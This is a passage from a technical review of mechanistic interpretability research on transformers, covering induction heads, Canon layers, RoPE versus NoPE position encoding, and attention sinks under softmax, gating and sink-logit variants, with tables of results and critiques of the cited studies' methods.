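The follow-up study, Allen-Zhu's 2026 part of *Physics of Language Models*, tests Canon layers in eight matched pairs of Llama-style models with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters. The models in each pair share the same data, data order, seed and learning rate. Canon layers increase the parameter count by at most 0.15%. At 8 billion parameters, the models with Canon needed about 30% fewer tokens to reach the same score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. In every setting, the worst run with Canon beat the best run without it on a 13-task average. In earlier runs with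 1.3 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, the gain from Canon was smaller than the variation between seeds.

Allen-Zhu explains the design with the same A B ... A example, in which Canon makes A's content available at B so that attention doesn't have to. But on a synthetic multi-step task, using Canon layers only in the first block recovered a small fraction of the gain, even though this is enough to give each token the information about its predecessor that a later induction head needs. Most of the benefit on that task must therefore come from something else. Allen-Zhu attributes it to later layers, where Canon helps a model learn short chains of steps before long ones.

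The matched pairs also differ in their use of RoPE. The Canon models apply it to only a quarter of each head's entries, because Canon already helps locate nearby tokens. In the most striking retrieval result, a model had to recall one of five birth years scattered through about 4,000 tokens of unrelated text. At 1.3 billion parameters, accuracy rose from 39.8% to 93.1% with Canon. Prompts of that length could exceed the 4,096-token training window, so the reduced RoPE may explain much of the gain. With 500 tokens of background, every Transformer scored at least 99.5%, with or without Canon.

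Developers have since put short convolutions into much larger open models. Allen-Zhu lists Inkling, which has 975 billion parameters and applies them to keys and values, and Marin 535B-A23B, which applies them to keys. If these models form induction heads through the shortcut, researchers who look for induction circuits by first finding a previous-token head could miss them.

Researchers measure heads much less often than loss. *Through the Bottleneck* (2026) classified all 192 heads of a model with multi-head latent attention and found five induction heads, all in layer 12. It suggests that the heads concentrate in one layer because this design derives both keys and values from the same compressed vector. That may be right, but the paper compares the model with Olsson and colleagues' models, which differ from it in far more than how they store keys and values. The score used to classify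 heads also measures only where a head attends, and the layer in which a head forms can vary between seeds of a single design.

### Induction heads without trained queries and keys

While smeared keys make one step easier, Dong, Noci and colleagues (2025) made another harder in *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?* They froze the query and key matrices at their random starting values and trained the rest of the model, tuning the hyperparameters separately for each design and task.

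Induction heads still formed on a task where the model is given a list of pairs and has to recall the partner of one item. A head in the first layer attended to the previous token, and a head in the second layer retrieved the correct partner, as in an ordinary model.

A little algebra shows how this is possible. Write $W'_V$ and $W'_O$ for the value and output matrices of the first head, which copies token $j-1$ into position $j$. Leaving aside normalisation and position encoding, the second head's logit contains the term

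$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{d_k}}\; x_i^\top \left(W_Q^\top W_K\right)\left(W'_O W'_V\right) x_{j-1}$$

For the head to match identical tokens, the product of the four matrices must act roughly like the identity. Training can normally adjust all four. With $W_Q$ and $W_K$ frozen, it can still adjust $W'_O W'_V$ to undo the random product of the frozen matrices, but in at most $d_k$ dimensions, the width of the head. This leaves less freedom than usual for telling many tokens apart.

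The first head has to attend to the previous token with random queries and keys. It could do this if all embeddings shared a common component. RoPE makes the score between two copies of that component depend only on distance, so training could produce a component for which some random head happens to favour a distance of one. It is unclear whether Dong and colleagues' models did this.

Accuracy held up well on some tasks and fell on others. The last column shows a stricter design, in which the attention weights themselves are random and fixed, so heads read from the same positions regardless of the text.

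| Task | Ordinary | Frozen queries and keys | Fixed random attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval, up to 30 pairs | 100% | 97.0% | 11.2% |
| Repeated induction steps | 99.99% | 96.7% | 48.6% |
| Ten-digit addition | 98.6% | 100% | 100% |
| Review sentiment | 90.6% | 90.9% | 92.6% |
| Loss on Wikipedia text (nats) | 2.78 | 3.07 | 3.73 |
| Loss on educational web text (nats) | 3.05 | 3.16 | 4.08 |

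Retrieval collapses in the last column, which confirms that induction needs attention that responds to the text. The query and key matrices don't have to be trained, because the rest of the network can learn to write vectors that random matrices will match.

Dong and colleagues call the frozen model competitive at language modelling. That is reasonable for the web text but overstates the result on the Wikipedia text, where the gap of 0.29 nats raises perplexity from about 16 to 22. The frozen model's retrieval also deteriorated sooner than the ordinary model's as the lists grew longer. Their evidence for the heads is a plotted example without knockouts, so some frozen models may solve part of the task in another way.

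Freezing also reduced memorisation. When the models had to memorise roughly 262,000 random associations, accuracy fell from 100% to 69%. The frozen model had only 8% fewer trainable parameters, but it stored 2.25 bits in each, compared with 2.98 without freezing. Trained queries and keys therefore seem to help a model store facts, which doesn't require induction heads.

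## Training runs that vary how position is encoded

The previous-token head that starts the ordinary induction circuit has to attend to the token one position back, whatever that token is. Queries and keys built only from content can't identify that position, so the head depends on how the model encodes position. RoPE, ALiBi, learned position vectors and NoPE differ in the positional information available for learning such a head.

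### How a rotation becomes a distance

Suppose RoPE turns one pair of entries in each query and key by 1 radian (about 57 degrees) per token, and that every token has the same key, (1, 0). At position 4, the key has turned by 4 radians to (−0.65, −0.76). A query of (1, 0) at position 5 turns to (0.28, −0.96). Their dot product is 0.54, the cosine of 1 radian. It is also 0.54 with the key at position 104 and the same query at position 105, because the dot product depends only on the difference between the two angles.

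Training can produce a previous-token head by turning the query back one radian before the position rotation, to (0.54, −0.84). The rotated query at position 5 then equals the rotated key at position 4, and their dot product is 1. At distance $d$, the pair contributes $\cos(d-1)$. The table compares it with a slow pair that turns by 0.0001 radians per token and has a query equal to the key.

| Distance in tokens | Fast pair, set for the previous token | Slow pair, query equal to key |
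|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.54 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.54 | 1.00 |
| 3 | −0.42 | 1.00 |
| 7 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 0.04 | 1.00 |
| 10,000 | −0.77 | 0.54 |

The fast pair distinguishes neighbouring tokens. Its score nearly repeats at distance 7, but a second pair with a slightly different speed removes the ambiguity. The slow pair's score barely changes with distance, up to thousands of tokens, so it depends on whether the query and key match in content.

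A slow pair would be very poor at implementing a previous-token head. Even if it were set for distance 1, its score there would exceed its scores at distances 0 and 2 by only 0.000000005 times the product of the query and key lengths. Ignoring the division by $\sqrt{d_k}$, a lead of 5 logits would require that product to be a billion, compared with about 11 for the fast pair.

### Which frequencies trained heads use

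In *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?*, Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues (2024) measured the average length of each rotated pair in Google's Gemma 7B. The slow pairs were the longest in every layer. Two of the 16 heads in the first layer stood out for using the fast pairs. One attends to the current token and the other to the previous token.

Length only limits how much a pair can contribute, so an intervention is better evidence. In *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?*, Bayram (2026) hid a random passphrase in a long text and zeroed parts of the queries and keys in the retrieval heads. Zeroing the 32 slowest-rotating of 128 entries cut recall from 100% to 18%, while zeroing 32 random entries left it at 98%. Doing the same to other heads in the same layers had no effect. The models are released ones that differ in many ways, but each comparison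 is within a single model.

Heads also learn different rotation speeds when those speeds are trainable. *AdaRoPE* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) made the speeds learnable for each head in models of up to 2.7 billion parameters, and deeper layers learned slower rotations. In a one-head toy model trained to report whether a marked token lay inside a window, the head used slower-rotating pairs when the window was wider.

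One matched comparison fits this division of labour less well. Barbero and colleagues trained 2-billion-parameter Gemma models from scratch and measured perplexity on Wikipedia text, which was 4.46 with RoPE and 4.86 with NoPE. Removing the rotation from the slowest quarter of the pairs gave 4.44, as they had predicted. But removing it from the fastest quarter gave 4.46, the same as with full RoPE.

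In heads as wide as Gemma's, the fastest remaining pair then turns by only 0.1 radians per token. For that pair to favour the previous token as strongly as before, the product of its query and key lengths would have to be about 90 times as large. The model must have used much longer vectors, combined many pairs, or found the previous token in some other way, but perplexity can't show which of these it did.

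### Slash patterns

Attention plots of released models often show bright diagonal lines, which appear when a head always attends to the token a fixed number of positions back. *Demystifying the Slash Pattern in Attention* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) traces these lines to RoPE acting on queries and keys that are nearly the same for every token, much as in the worked example. The study covered Gemma 7B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3 8B. Some of the lines in Qwen were more than 500 tokens from the main diagonal.

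The vectors are nearly constant because token embeddings point in broadly similar directions, forming a narrow cone, and these heads' query and key matrices project them onto the cone's axis. If $\theta_l$ is the speed of pair $l$, the logit becomes a sum of waves in the distance:

$$s_{ij} \approx \sum_l A_l \cos\big(\theta_l (i-j) + \varphi_l\big)$$

The sizes $A_l$ and phases $\varphi_l$ hardly vary from token to token, so the waves add up to a peak at the same distance everywhere. The fast and medium pairs contribute most. When Cheng and colleagues replaced ordinary prompts with random tokens, the diagonals stayed. (*Positional versus Symbolic Attention Heads* (2026) uses a related test, which shuffles the tokens and checks whether a head's pattern stays in place or moves with them.)

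Without RoPE, constant queries and keys would give every earlier token the same weight, so the diagonal in these heads comes directly from the encoding. Training still has to set the phases, which determine the distance at which attention peaks. The head's function, such as moving information one position forward, may be just as necessary in a model without RoPE.

### Building a previous-token head another way

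Li (2026), in *Fingerprint, Not Blueprint*, measured how much the matrix $W_Q^\top W_K$ acts like a rotation in the strongest previous-token heads of seven released models. In the three RoPE models, these heads typically ranked between the 79th and 89th percentiles of all heads on this measure. In the other four models, three with learned positions and one with ALiBi, they ranked between the 14th and 26th.

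The contrast makes sense because a head with learned positions can match the vectors of neighbouring positions directly, while ALiBi adds its distance penalty outside the queries and keys. But ALiBi's penalty is smallest for the current token, so the queries and keys still have to shift attention away from that token.

Seven released models differ in much more than position encoding, so Li also trained two-layer attention-only models from scratch, with five seeds per design. Each sequence had its own randomly drawn rule that usually determined which token followed each token, so the models had to learn induction.

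Some runs carried a penalty that blocked the usual solution. In the worked example, the fast pair's score splits into two parts:

$$\cos(d-1) = 0.54\cos d + 0.84\sin d$$

Only the sine part distinguishes a token one place back from a token one place ahead. Without it, the score peaks at the current token. One penalty suppressed the sine part, and another forced $W_Q^\top W_K$ to be symmetric, so that swapping the query and key tokens would leave the score unchanged before any rotation.

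| Encoding | Constraint | Steps until induction formed |
|---|---|---|
| Learned positions | none | 600 |
| Learned positions | symmetric matrix | 1,740 |
| RoPE | none | 940 |
| RoPE | sine part suppressed | about 1,300 |
| RoPE | symmetric matrix | about 1,560 |

Every design ended with strong previous-token and induction heads and solved the task equally well. These models did the same job in a different way, but later in training.

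Even with the sine part suppressed, the head's attention peaked one position back. Cosines alone can produce this peak if some have negative coefficients. For instance, $\cos(d/2) - 0.3\cos d$ equals 0.700, 0.715 and 0.665 at distances 0, 1 and 2. The peak at distance 1 is so slight that training may well take longer to find such a solution. Some of the delay may also come from the penalty competing with the task.

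In the released model Pythia-410M, Li removed the sine part from one previous-token head, and the loss on repeated sequences rose from 0.52 to 2.24 nats. That finished circuit depends heavily on RoPE's directional signal, but a model trained without the signal can still build an induction circuit, so the knockout doesn't show that the signal is necessary for learning one.

In the unconstrained runs, induction formed after 600 steps with learned positions and after 940 with RoPE. Huang, Roth and colleagues (2026) report a compatible result in *Dissecting Multimodal In-Context Learning*, where RoPE raised the data complexity that small transformers trained on artificial data needed for in-context learning. Neither result is much evidence about timing in large language models.

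### What NoPE models learn

Kazemnejad, Padhi and colleagues (2023) published an influential early matched comparison that included models with no positional encoding (NoPE), *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers*. They trained models of about 107 million parameters with five treatments of position on ten tasks, such as copying and addition, with three seeds each. The NoPE models performed best on inputs longer than those in training.

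Kazemnejad and colleagues compared attention patterns between designs. NoPE's patterns were most similar to those of models with T5's relative bias, which adds a learned number to each attention logit according to distance, and least similar to those of models with absolute positions or RoPE. They concluded that NoPE models learn a relative encoding. They also proved that NoPE models can represent such an encoding, because the first layer can recover positions from the causal mask and later layers can compare them.

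The measurement doesn't fully support the conclusion. For each layer, the comparison used only the most similar pair of heads, one from each model. Two models would look similar at a layer if each had one head there that always attended to the current token, even if all their other heads differed. The study also included no interventions, so it showed that the attention patterns were similar but not that the models shared a mechanism.

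Their ranking of the designs is also open to question. *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (2024) points out that the absolute-position models were never trained on the later positions, and argues that NoPE provides a weaker position signal than an absolute encoding does.

Studies disagree on whether NoPE models perform worse at ordinary lengths. Kazemnejad and colleagues found similar perplexity for NoPE, RoPE and ALiBi in models of about a billion parameters trained on code. *Length Generalization of Causal Transformers without Position Encoding* (2024) found that a 1.1-billion-parameter NoPE model performed close to its RoPE counterpart. In Barbero and colleagues' Gemma models, however, NoPE was 0.085 nats worse than RoPE on Wikipedia text. In *Extending the Context of Pretrained LLMs by Dropping Their Positional Embeddings*, Gelberg, Eguchi and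 colleagues (2025) also found that NoPE performed worse than RoPE throughout training, in half-billion-parameter models trained on 16 billion tokens.

Gelberg and colleagues attribute this to the start of training, when all token embeddings are small and nearly alike. A NoPE head then weights every earlier token about equally, so its outputs are also nearly alike and the next layer has little to distinguish positions by. They prove that this limits the gradients that could make attention favour particular positions. The gradients they measured towards previous-token attention were smaller under NoPE in every layer, and the gap grew with depth. RoPE heads avoid the problem because rotation distinguishes positions even when the tokens are identical.

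Gu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Deconstructing Positional Information*, trained six-layer models to classify the distance between two trigger words, using six treatments of position with five seeds each. RoPE did best and absolute positions came second, but models with NoPE or T5's relative bias failed to learn the task. In the RoPE model, zeroing a single head in the first layer cut accuracy by about 60%, while zeroing any other head had little effect.

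The NoPE models had no such head, but they hadn't learned the task, so there was no solution to find. The absolute-position models are more informative. Gu and colleagues found the work concentrated in one head only under RoPE, so models with absolute positions presumably spread it over several heads.

### Mixing RoPE and NoPE heads

Trinity Large and Muse Spark Open use RoPE in some layers and NoPE in the rest. Liu, He and Qiu (2026), in *Mechanics of Long-Context Hybrid Models Part 1.1*, trained hybrids of this kind and others with both RoPE and NoPE heads in every layer. The models had 376 million to 3 billion parameters and were trained on 50 billion tokens in texts of about 4,000 tokens. Both types of hybrid had a lower training loss than models with RoPE throughout.

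Liu and colleagues studied models with equal numbers of RoPE and NoPE heads in each layer. When a text contained a fact to retrieve, the fact was more often among a NoPE head's 64 most-attended positions than a RoPE head's. NoPE heads also had higher attention entropy, and more of them kept attending to distant tokens. Judging only by these patterns, long-context tasks would seem to depend mainly on the NoPE heads.

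However, adding random noise to the RoPE heads reduced performance more than adding the same noise to the NoPE heads. The researchers added noise to one group of heads at a time and increased its variance. They measured performance at the training length of 4,000 tokens on RULER and BABILong, two sets of retrieval and state-tracking tasks.

Liu and colleagues infer that NoPE heads locate information coarsely and that RoPE heads filter out the noise. The test shows that the tasks depend more on intact RoPE heads, but it doesn't show that they filter anything. Some RoPE heads may be previous-token heads, and damaging those would disrupt retrieval even if no RoPE head read the fact.

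Another of their hybrids, which paired NoPE heads with heads limited to a 128-token window, supports this reading. The windowed heads can't attend to a distant fact directly, yet noise in them still did more damage than noise in the NoPE heads.

They ran the noise test only on models with equal numbers of RoPE and NoPE heads in each layer. In models that alternate the two types by layer, they compared attention patterns and found the same contrast between RoPE and NoPE. They also found that RoPE heads attend to the fact less often as the share of NoPE heads rises, possibly because the search moves to the NoPE heads. Both findings rest on attention patterns alone, without a causal test.

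### Removing RoPE after training

Gelberg and colleagues trained a half-billion-parameter RoPE model on 14 billion tokens, then removed RoPE from every layer and trained the model on 2 billion more, a method they call DroPE. The resulting model matched the perplexity of one that kept RoPE for all 16 billion tokens, and beat one trained without positional encoding (NoPE) from the start.

Comparing the converted model with the NoPE model separates what a NoPE model can compute from what it learns. Both have the same architecture and saw the same number of tokens, so the gap between them comes from how they were trained. The method also works on finished models. After conversion, a 360-million-parameter SmolLM model recovered over 95% of its benchmark performance within 5 billion tokens, although that experiment also added QK-norm.

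They also tested retrieval at twice the training length, where RoPE's slow pairs reach angles that did not occur in training. The usual remedy, rescaling, slows those pairs down and barely changes the fast ones. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, one form of rescaling preserved a position-based head's attention pattern but shifted a content-matching head's attention among the tokens around its target. The table gives success rates for the half-billion-parameter models.

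| Model | Retrieve facts for several keys | Retrieve the fact for one key among several |
|---|---|---|
| DroPE | 28.0% | 41.6% |
| NoPE from the start | 9.2% | 36.2% |
| RoPE with rescaling (NTK) | 21.1% | 19.4% |
| ALiBi | 5.2% | 0.0% |
| RoPE unchanged | 0.0% | 0.0% |

ALiBi's poor result is unsurprising for distant facts, because a penalty of 1/256 per token lowers the attention logit of a fact 2,560 tokens back by 10. But *When Attention Goes Blind* (2026) reports a numerical failure in ALiBi, so some of the gap between ALiBi and RoPE may come from numerical errors rather than the design.

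It isn't clear what happens to a previous-token head during the conversion. If its queries and keys are nearly constant, as Cheng and colleagues found in slash heads, removing RoPE should immediately flatten its attention. During the remaining training, the head could relearn its pattern from position information in the residual stream, or other heads could start attending to the previous token instead. Perplexity and retrieval scores can't distinguish these outcomes, but ablating the same heads before and after the conversion could.

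## Training runs that change the softmax or add a gate: attention sinks

A previous-token head can read useful information at almost every position, but many other heads are useful only at certain tokens. At other tokens, their attention weights must still sum to one, and most of the weight usually goes to an attention sink.

Researchers have eliminated attention sinks by changing the softmax, adding a gate or giving each head an extra key. It is still unclear whether the inactive heads then become active or stay inactive by some other means.

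### How a sink switches a head off

Suppose a text has a start marker and 99 other tokens. The marker's value vector has length 0.05, and every other value vector has length 1. If the marker's logit is 8 and the other logits are 0, the marker gets 97% of the weight and the head's output has length at most 0.08, so the head does almost nothing. If a later query matches one of the other tokens with a logit of 12, that token gets 98% of the weight and the head copies its value nearly intact. The marker's logit acts as a threshold that a match has to exceed before the head has much effect.

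In *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024) found that the first token's value vector in Llama 3 8B has a much smaller norm than other tokens' value vectors. Its key vector also has a small norm, but it points in much the same direction as the queries, which gives the token a high logit.

*A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) trains a single head on a task that requires such a switch. The head must output nothing for flagged tokens and reproduce its input for all others, so a head that is always off fails the task. The trained head had a sink value close to zero, and one direction dominated its query-key matrix, as one would expect if that direction detects the flag.

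### Counting sinks

Most studies use a measure that Gu and colleagues proposed, the sink rate. For a text of $T$ tokens, it takes each head's average weight on the first token and counts the heads where this average exceeds a threshold:

$$\alpha_h = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} A^{(h)}_{i1}, \qquad \text{sink rate} = \text{share of heads with } \alpha_h > 0.3$$

Gu and colleagues chose a threshold of 0.3 because it is strict without being very sensitive to text length, and they fixed $T$ at 64. A head that always spread its weight evenly would average 0.07. By this measure, 99% of the heads in Llama 3 8B and 77% of those in GPT2-XL have a sink.

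The sink rate leaves out the value vectors, so it can't distinguish a head that does nothing from one that copies something useful from the first token. It also can't be compared with sink mass, the average share of attention on the first token, which some studies report instead.

### Position encoding, normalisation and head width

Gu and colleagues trained models of about 60 million parameters, not counting embeddings, on 5 billion tokens each and varied the position encoding.

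| Position encoding | Sink rate | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|
| RoPE | 18.2% | 3.73 |
| NoPE | 20.4% | 3.81 |
| ALiBi | 20.8% | 3.71 |
| Fixed absolute positions | 32.7% | 3.74 |
| Learned absolute positions | 33.1% | 3.79 |
| Relative bias | 35.5% | 5.45 |

Sinks formed in every model, even the relative-bias one, which trained badly. Each model has 80 heads, so NoPE and RoPE differ by only about two heads, which is too small a difference to rank them.

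The position encoding does seem to affect how a model recognises the first token. When Gu and colleagues fed released models a single repeated token, the sink rate fell to zero in Llama and Mistral models, which use RoPE, but only to 62% in GPT2-XL, which has learned positions. With RoPE or NoPE, every position in such a text ends up with the same vector, so nothing marks the first one, whereas GPT-2's position vectors still distinguish it.

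In a larger study, *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) found another case where the sink stays but the mechanism that produces it changes. They trained Llama-style models with 7 billion parameters. (The text gives a budget of 100 billion tokens, but the listed 5,000 steps of 2 million tokens come to 10 billion.) In such models, an early layer makes a few entries in the first token's vector extremely large. These entries are known as massive activations. Normalisation then makes the vector nearly the same in every text, which gives heads a constant key to match.

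Sun and colleagues added a second normalisation at the output of each sub-layer. The largest activation fell from 3,818 to 520, but the sink rate barely changed, from 46.0% to 44.7%. Their version of the sink rate counts a sink anywhere in the first half of the text. When they replaced the normalisation with a function that squashes each entry separately, the largest activation fell to 153 and the sink rate rose to 61.0%. A plot of attention would show a sink in all three models, though in two of them it must form without very large activations.

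Head width had a much larger effect on the sink rate. Sun and colleagues varied it in two sets of runs, one always with 32 heads per layer and the other with more heads to compensate when each was narrower.

| Head width | Sink rate, 32 heads | Perplexity | Sink rate, equal total width | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 4.1% | 11.3 | 11.0% | 10.7 |
| 16 | 9.8% | 10.8 | 30.8% | 10.4 |
| 32 | 27.9% | 10.5 | 41.1% | 10.3 |
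| 64 | 37.7% | 10.3 | 44.1% | 10.2 |
| 128 | 46.0% | 10.1 | 46.0% | 10.1 |

Poor model quality can't fully explain why models with narrow heads have fewer sinks. These models do perform worse, and poorly trained models tend to have fewer sinks whatever their design. But a model with heads of normal width and too low a learning rate also reached a perplexity of 10.7, and its sink rate was 31.8%, compared with 11.0% for the model with 512 narrow heads.

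Sun and colleagues suggest that a narrow head has too few dimensions to separate the sink's key from the other keys. That is plausible, but the sink rate alone can't show whether narrow heads still switch off in some other way.

### An extra key with nothing to copy

If heads attend to the first token only because its value vector is short, a key with a value of zero should work better as a sink. Gu and colleagues gave each head a learned extra key with its value fixed at zero. In the trained model, 73% of heads had a sink on the extra key and none had one on the first token. Loss was 3.72, compared with 3.73 without the extra key. Adding a learned value without a key left the sink rate on the first token almost unchanged, at 17.5%.

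They then trained more models in which the extra key's value was a fixed vector of increasing length.

| Length of the extra key's value | Heads with a sink on the extra key | Heads with a sink on the first token |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.3% | 0.0% |
| 1 | 70.0% | 0.1% |
| 5 | 44.4% | 3.7% |
| 20 | 1.5% | 25.9% |

This is some of the best causal evidence about what sinks are for. The extra key is useful to the heads because attending to it adds nothing to their output. The key was available in every run and loss hardly changed, but when attending to it added a large vector to the head's output, the sink moved back to the first token.

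Gu and colleagues also removed learned sink tokens and biases from models after training. No sink reappeared on the first token, and performance dropped sharply, so the models depended on those tokens and biases.

The learned sink logit in gpt-oss works like a key with a value of zero. If $b_h$ is the head's sink logit, the weights on real tokens become

$$A_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{e^{b_h} + \sum_{m \le i} e^{s_{im}}}$$

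Wang (2026), in *Abstention and Noise Filtering*, compared this design with seven others in models of 10 to 350 million parameters, with three seeds per design and size. Some designs multiply each value by a gate computed from that value, using either its length or a learned direction. Wang measured the attention weights and, before any gating, the length of the first token's value. These are the results for one seed at 124 million parameters.

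| Design | Weight on first token | Weight on sink logit | Length of first token's value relative to later ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary softmax | 6.0% | none | 0.42 |
| Sink logit | 0.5% | 31.1% | 0.99 |
| Gate from the value's length | 3.7% | none | 0.65 |
| Gate from a learned direction | 7.1% | none | 1.16 |

With a sink logit, the first token is an ordinary token with a value vector of normal length. The gated model in the last row still has the sink pattern, but the mechanism is different. Although its sink on the first token is slightly stronger than the ordinary model's, the value vector there is full length and the gate suppresses it. From attention plots alone, this gate would seem to have had no effect.

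The sink logit's share of the attention weight grew with model size, from 12% at 10 million parameters to 53% at 350 million, but its benefit didn't grow with it. The sink logit lowered loss by 0.0185 nats at 10 million parameters and by 0.0052 at 124 million. At 350 million, the three seeds gave improvements of 0.0013, 0.0271 and 0.0026 nats, which are too scattered to support a firm conclusion. Wang suggests that larger models without a sink logit already imitate one well, so adding one helps them little.

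Wang also added noise, taken from the value vectors of other texts, to the shortest quarter of each head's value vectors in the trained models. At a moderate noise level, loss rose by 0.110 nats with ordinary softmax and by 0.021 nats with a sink logit. The ordinary model placed 36% of its attention on the corrupted values and the sink-logit model placed 20%. Wang attributes the entire difference in loss increase to this difference in attention.

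The result supports the idea that ordinary heads put their attention on tokens with short value vectors when no token is relevant. But the noise also affected many tokens besides the first, and the first token gets only 6% of the attention. Corrupting only the first token's value would be a cleaner test of the sink.

To see whether the pattern holds in a large model, Wang examined the released gpt-oss-20b on Wikipedia text. The sink logits received 48% of the attention weight in the windowed layers and 34% in the full-attention layers. Of the weight on real tokens, the first token received 0.3% in the windowed layers, where it is outside most tokens' attention window, and 6.4% in the full-attention layers. These figures agree with the results from the small models, but there is no version of gpt-oss-20b trained without sink logits to compare them with.

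### Moving the switch into a gate

A gate on a head's output is another way to do nothing. With one gate per head, the output becomes

$$r'_i = \sigma(w \cdot x_i)\, r_i$$

where $w$ is a learned vector and $\sigma$ is the logistic function.

Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, tested gates in an ordinary transformer with 1.7 billion parameters and in a mixture-of-experts model that uses 2.5 billion of its 15 billion parameters for each token. They trained on up to 3.5 trillion tokens. Gating the outputs of the attention heads cut the average share of attention on the first token from 46.7% to 4.8%. In one layer, the share fell from 83% to 4%.

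Gates also improved the models. After 400 billion training tokens, adding one gate per head, which took 1.6 million extra parameters, lowered the larger model's perplexity from 6.03 to 5.79. Adding 400 million parameters of extra experts instead lowered it only to 5.96. Part of the benefit probably comes from easier training, because Qiu and colleagues found that gated models could be trained at learning rates that made ungated ones diverge.

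None of this shows that the gate does what the sink did. Sun and colleagues came closer to testing this by varying what the gate can respond to in their 7-billion-parameter models.

| Gate | Sink rate | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.0% | 10.1 |
| One per head, computed from the current representation | 6.4% | 10.1 |
| One shared by all heads, computed from the current representation | 31.2% | 10.2 |
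| One per head, a learned constant | 41.3% | 10.1 |
| Computed from position only | 41.1% | 10.1 |
| Computed from the token's embedding only | 31.1% | 10.0 |

All these gates can shrink a head's output, but only the gate that can switch each head on and off according to the context removed most of the sinks. This is expected if sinks also switch heads on and off according to the context, and it counts against the idea that any gate removes sinks simply by making training smoother. The comparison shows which gates make sinks unnecessary, but it doesn't show that a trained gate closes at the tokens where the head would otherwise have used a sink. One could test this by holding a trained model's gates open at those tokens and measuring the loss.

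Adding a gate doesn't remove attention sinks if the gate doesn't learn to close during training. In *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, Rizwan, Abdus Salam and Uddin (2026) trained four designs with about a million parameters each on an artificial retrieval task. Sink mass averaged 0.316 without a gate and 0.261 with one. The three ungated seeds were 0.455, 0.089 and 0.405, a spread much larger than the 0.055 difference between the averages, so Rizwan and colleagues rightly call the comparison inconclusive.

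They also suggest that the effect was weak because the gates were mostly open. The average gate value was 0.69 after 1,500 training steps, compared with 0.12 in Qiu and colleagues' model. The two other designs they tested replaced most attention layers with recurrent ones and never learned the task, so the sink figures for those designs are weak evidence of what they do in a working model.

### Weights that need not sum to one

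The third approach is to drop the requirement that creates the problem, namely that attention weights sum to one. Gu and colleagues replaced the exponential in the softmax with the sigmoid function. When they still divided the weights by their sum, the sink rate was 30.2%. Without that division it was 0.4%, and the loss was slightly lower (3.70 against 3.74). These two models differ only in whether the weights must sum to one, so comparing them isolates the effect of that constraint. At a billion parameters, the sink rate was 45.1% with ordinary softmax and 2.5% with unnormalised sigmoids, but the sigmoid model's loss was slightly higher (3.10 against 3.07).

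The sink rate is a poor measure of whether heads in these models still do nothing, because Gu and colleagues had to rescale each row of attention weights to sum to one before computing it. A head with a weight of 0.001 on every token outputs almost nothing, unlike a head with 0.5 on every token, but the two have identical rows after rescaling.

Zuhri, Fuadi and Aji (2025), in *Softpick*, looked at silent heads more directly. Their replacement for the softmax is

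$$\mathrm{softpick}(s)_j = \frac{\max(e^{s_j}-1,\ 0)}{\sum_m \left|e^{s_m}-1\right|}$$

A token with a logit of zero or below gets zero weight. With logits of 2, −1 and −1, the weights are 0.83, 0 and 0. If no logit is positive, the head outputs zero.

In models with 340 million parameters trained on 52 billion tokens, softpick reduced the sink rate from 63.4% to zero, and training loss was within 0.004 nats of the softmax model's. In models with 1.8 billion parameters trained on 104 billion tokens, it reduced the sink rate from 15.0% to zero, but training loss was 0.12 nats higher than the softmax model's, and accuracy on a word-prediction test fell from 49.4% to 43.5%.

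Zuhri and colleagues show a head that had a strong sink under softmax. In the model trained with softpick, the head in the same place was completely off for one text and attended to a few specific tokens in two others. This is suggestive, but heads in the same place in two separately trained models may not have the same function.

Their knockout is better evidence. They switched off every head that was silent on at least 95% of tokens, which was 9% of heads in the smaller model and 21% in the larger one. Perplexity rose from 26.5 to 65.4 in the smaller model, so those heads were important at the few tokens where they were active, much like the head in the worked example. In the larger model, perplexity rose only from 20.9 to 21.5, so most of its silent heads do seem to be wasted. That may be one reason softpick did worse at this size.

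In a set of shorter runs at 340 million parameters, Zuhri and colleagues measured sink rates of 34.9% with softmax, 8.8% with a sink logit, 2.0% with a gate and zero with softpick. Another variant can also output all zeros, but its weights sum to one whenever any logit is positive. Its sink rate was 25.6%, so being able to output zero in some cases is not enough to prevent sinks.

### Sinks at positions that training never scores

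Two experiments removed sinks without changing the attention design. Rizwan and colleagues trained their ungated model either to predict every token or to predict only the answer at the end. Sink mass was 0.316 in the first case and 0.049 in the second, where it varied very little between seeds. They conclude that the training objective, not the architecture, produces the sink.

Sun and colleagues ran a similar experiment at 7 billion parameters, leaving the first 1,023 positions out of the loss. The sink rate fell from 46.0% to 13.0%, and perplexity stayed at 10.1. They conclude that sinks mainly help heads focus on nearby text when predicting from short contexts.

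Both conclusions are limited by where the researchers measured attention. Sun and colleagues computed the sink rate on texts of 64 tokens, but the altered model never had to make a prediction that early in a text. Rizwan and colleagues averaged over all positions, nearly all of which were excluded from the loss. Training puts less pressure on a head to keep its output small at positions where that output hardly affects the loss. The experiments show that sinks depend on this pressure, but they don't show that the models lacked sinks at the positions included in the loss.

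Rizwan and colleagues also go too far in dismissing architecture, since Gu and colleagues removed nearly all sinks by changing only the normalisation. Rizwan and colleagues' models had barely learned to retrieve. Both answered about a third of the questions correctly, while returning any one of the four values in the text would have scored 25%.

### Useful, or an artefact?

Barbero and colleagues consider sinks useful because they let a head do nothing, which avoids mixing tokens needlessly, and Ran-Milo proves that sinks are unavoidable for certain tasks. Trained models also depend on them. Rizwan and colleagues describe earlier work in which deleting the first few tokens from a model's cache raised perplexity by orders of magnitude.

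Sun and colleagues call sinks a learned workaround and point out that models without them can be just as good. The massive activations that often accompany sinks also make it harder to store a model's numbers at low precision.

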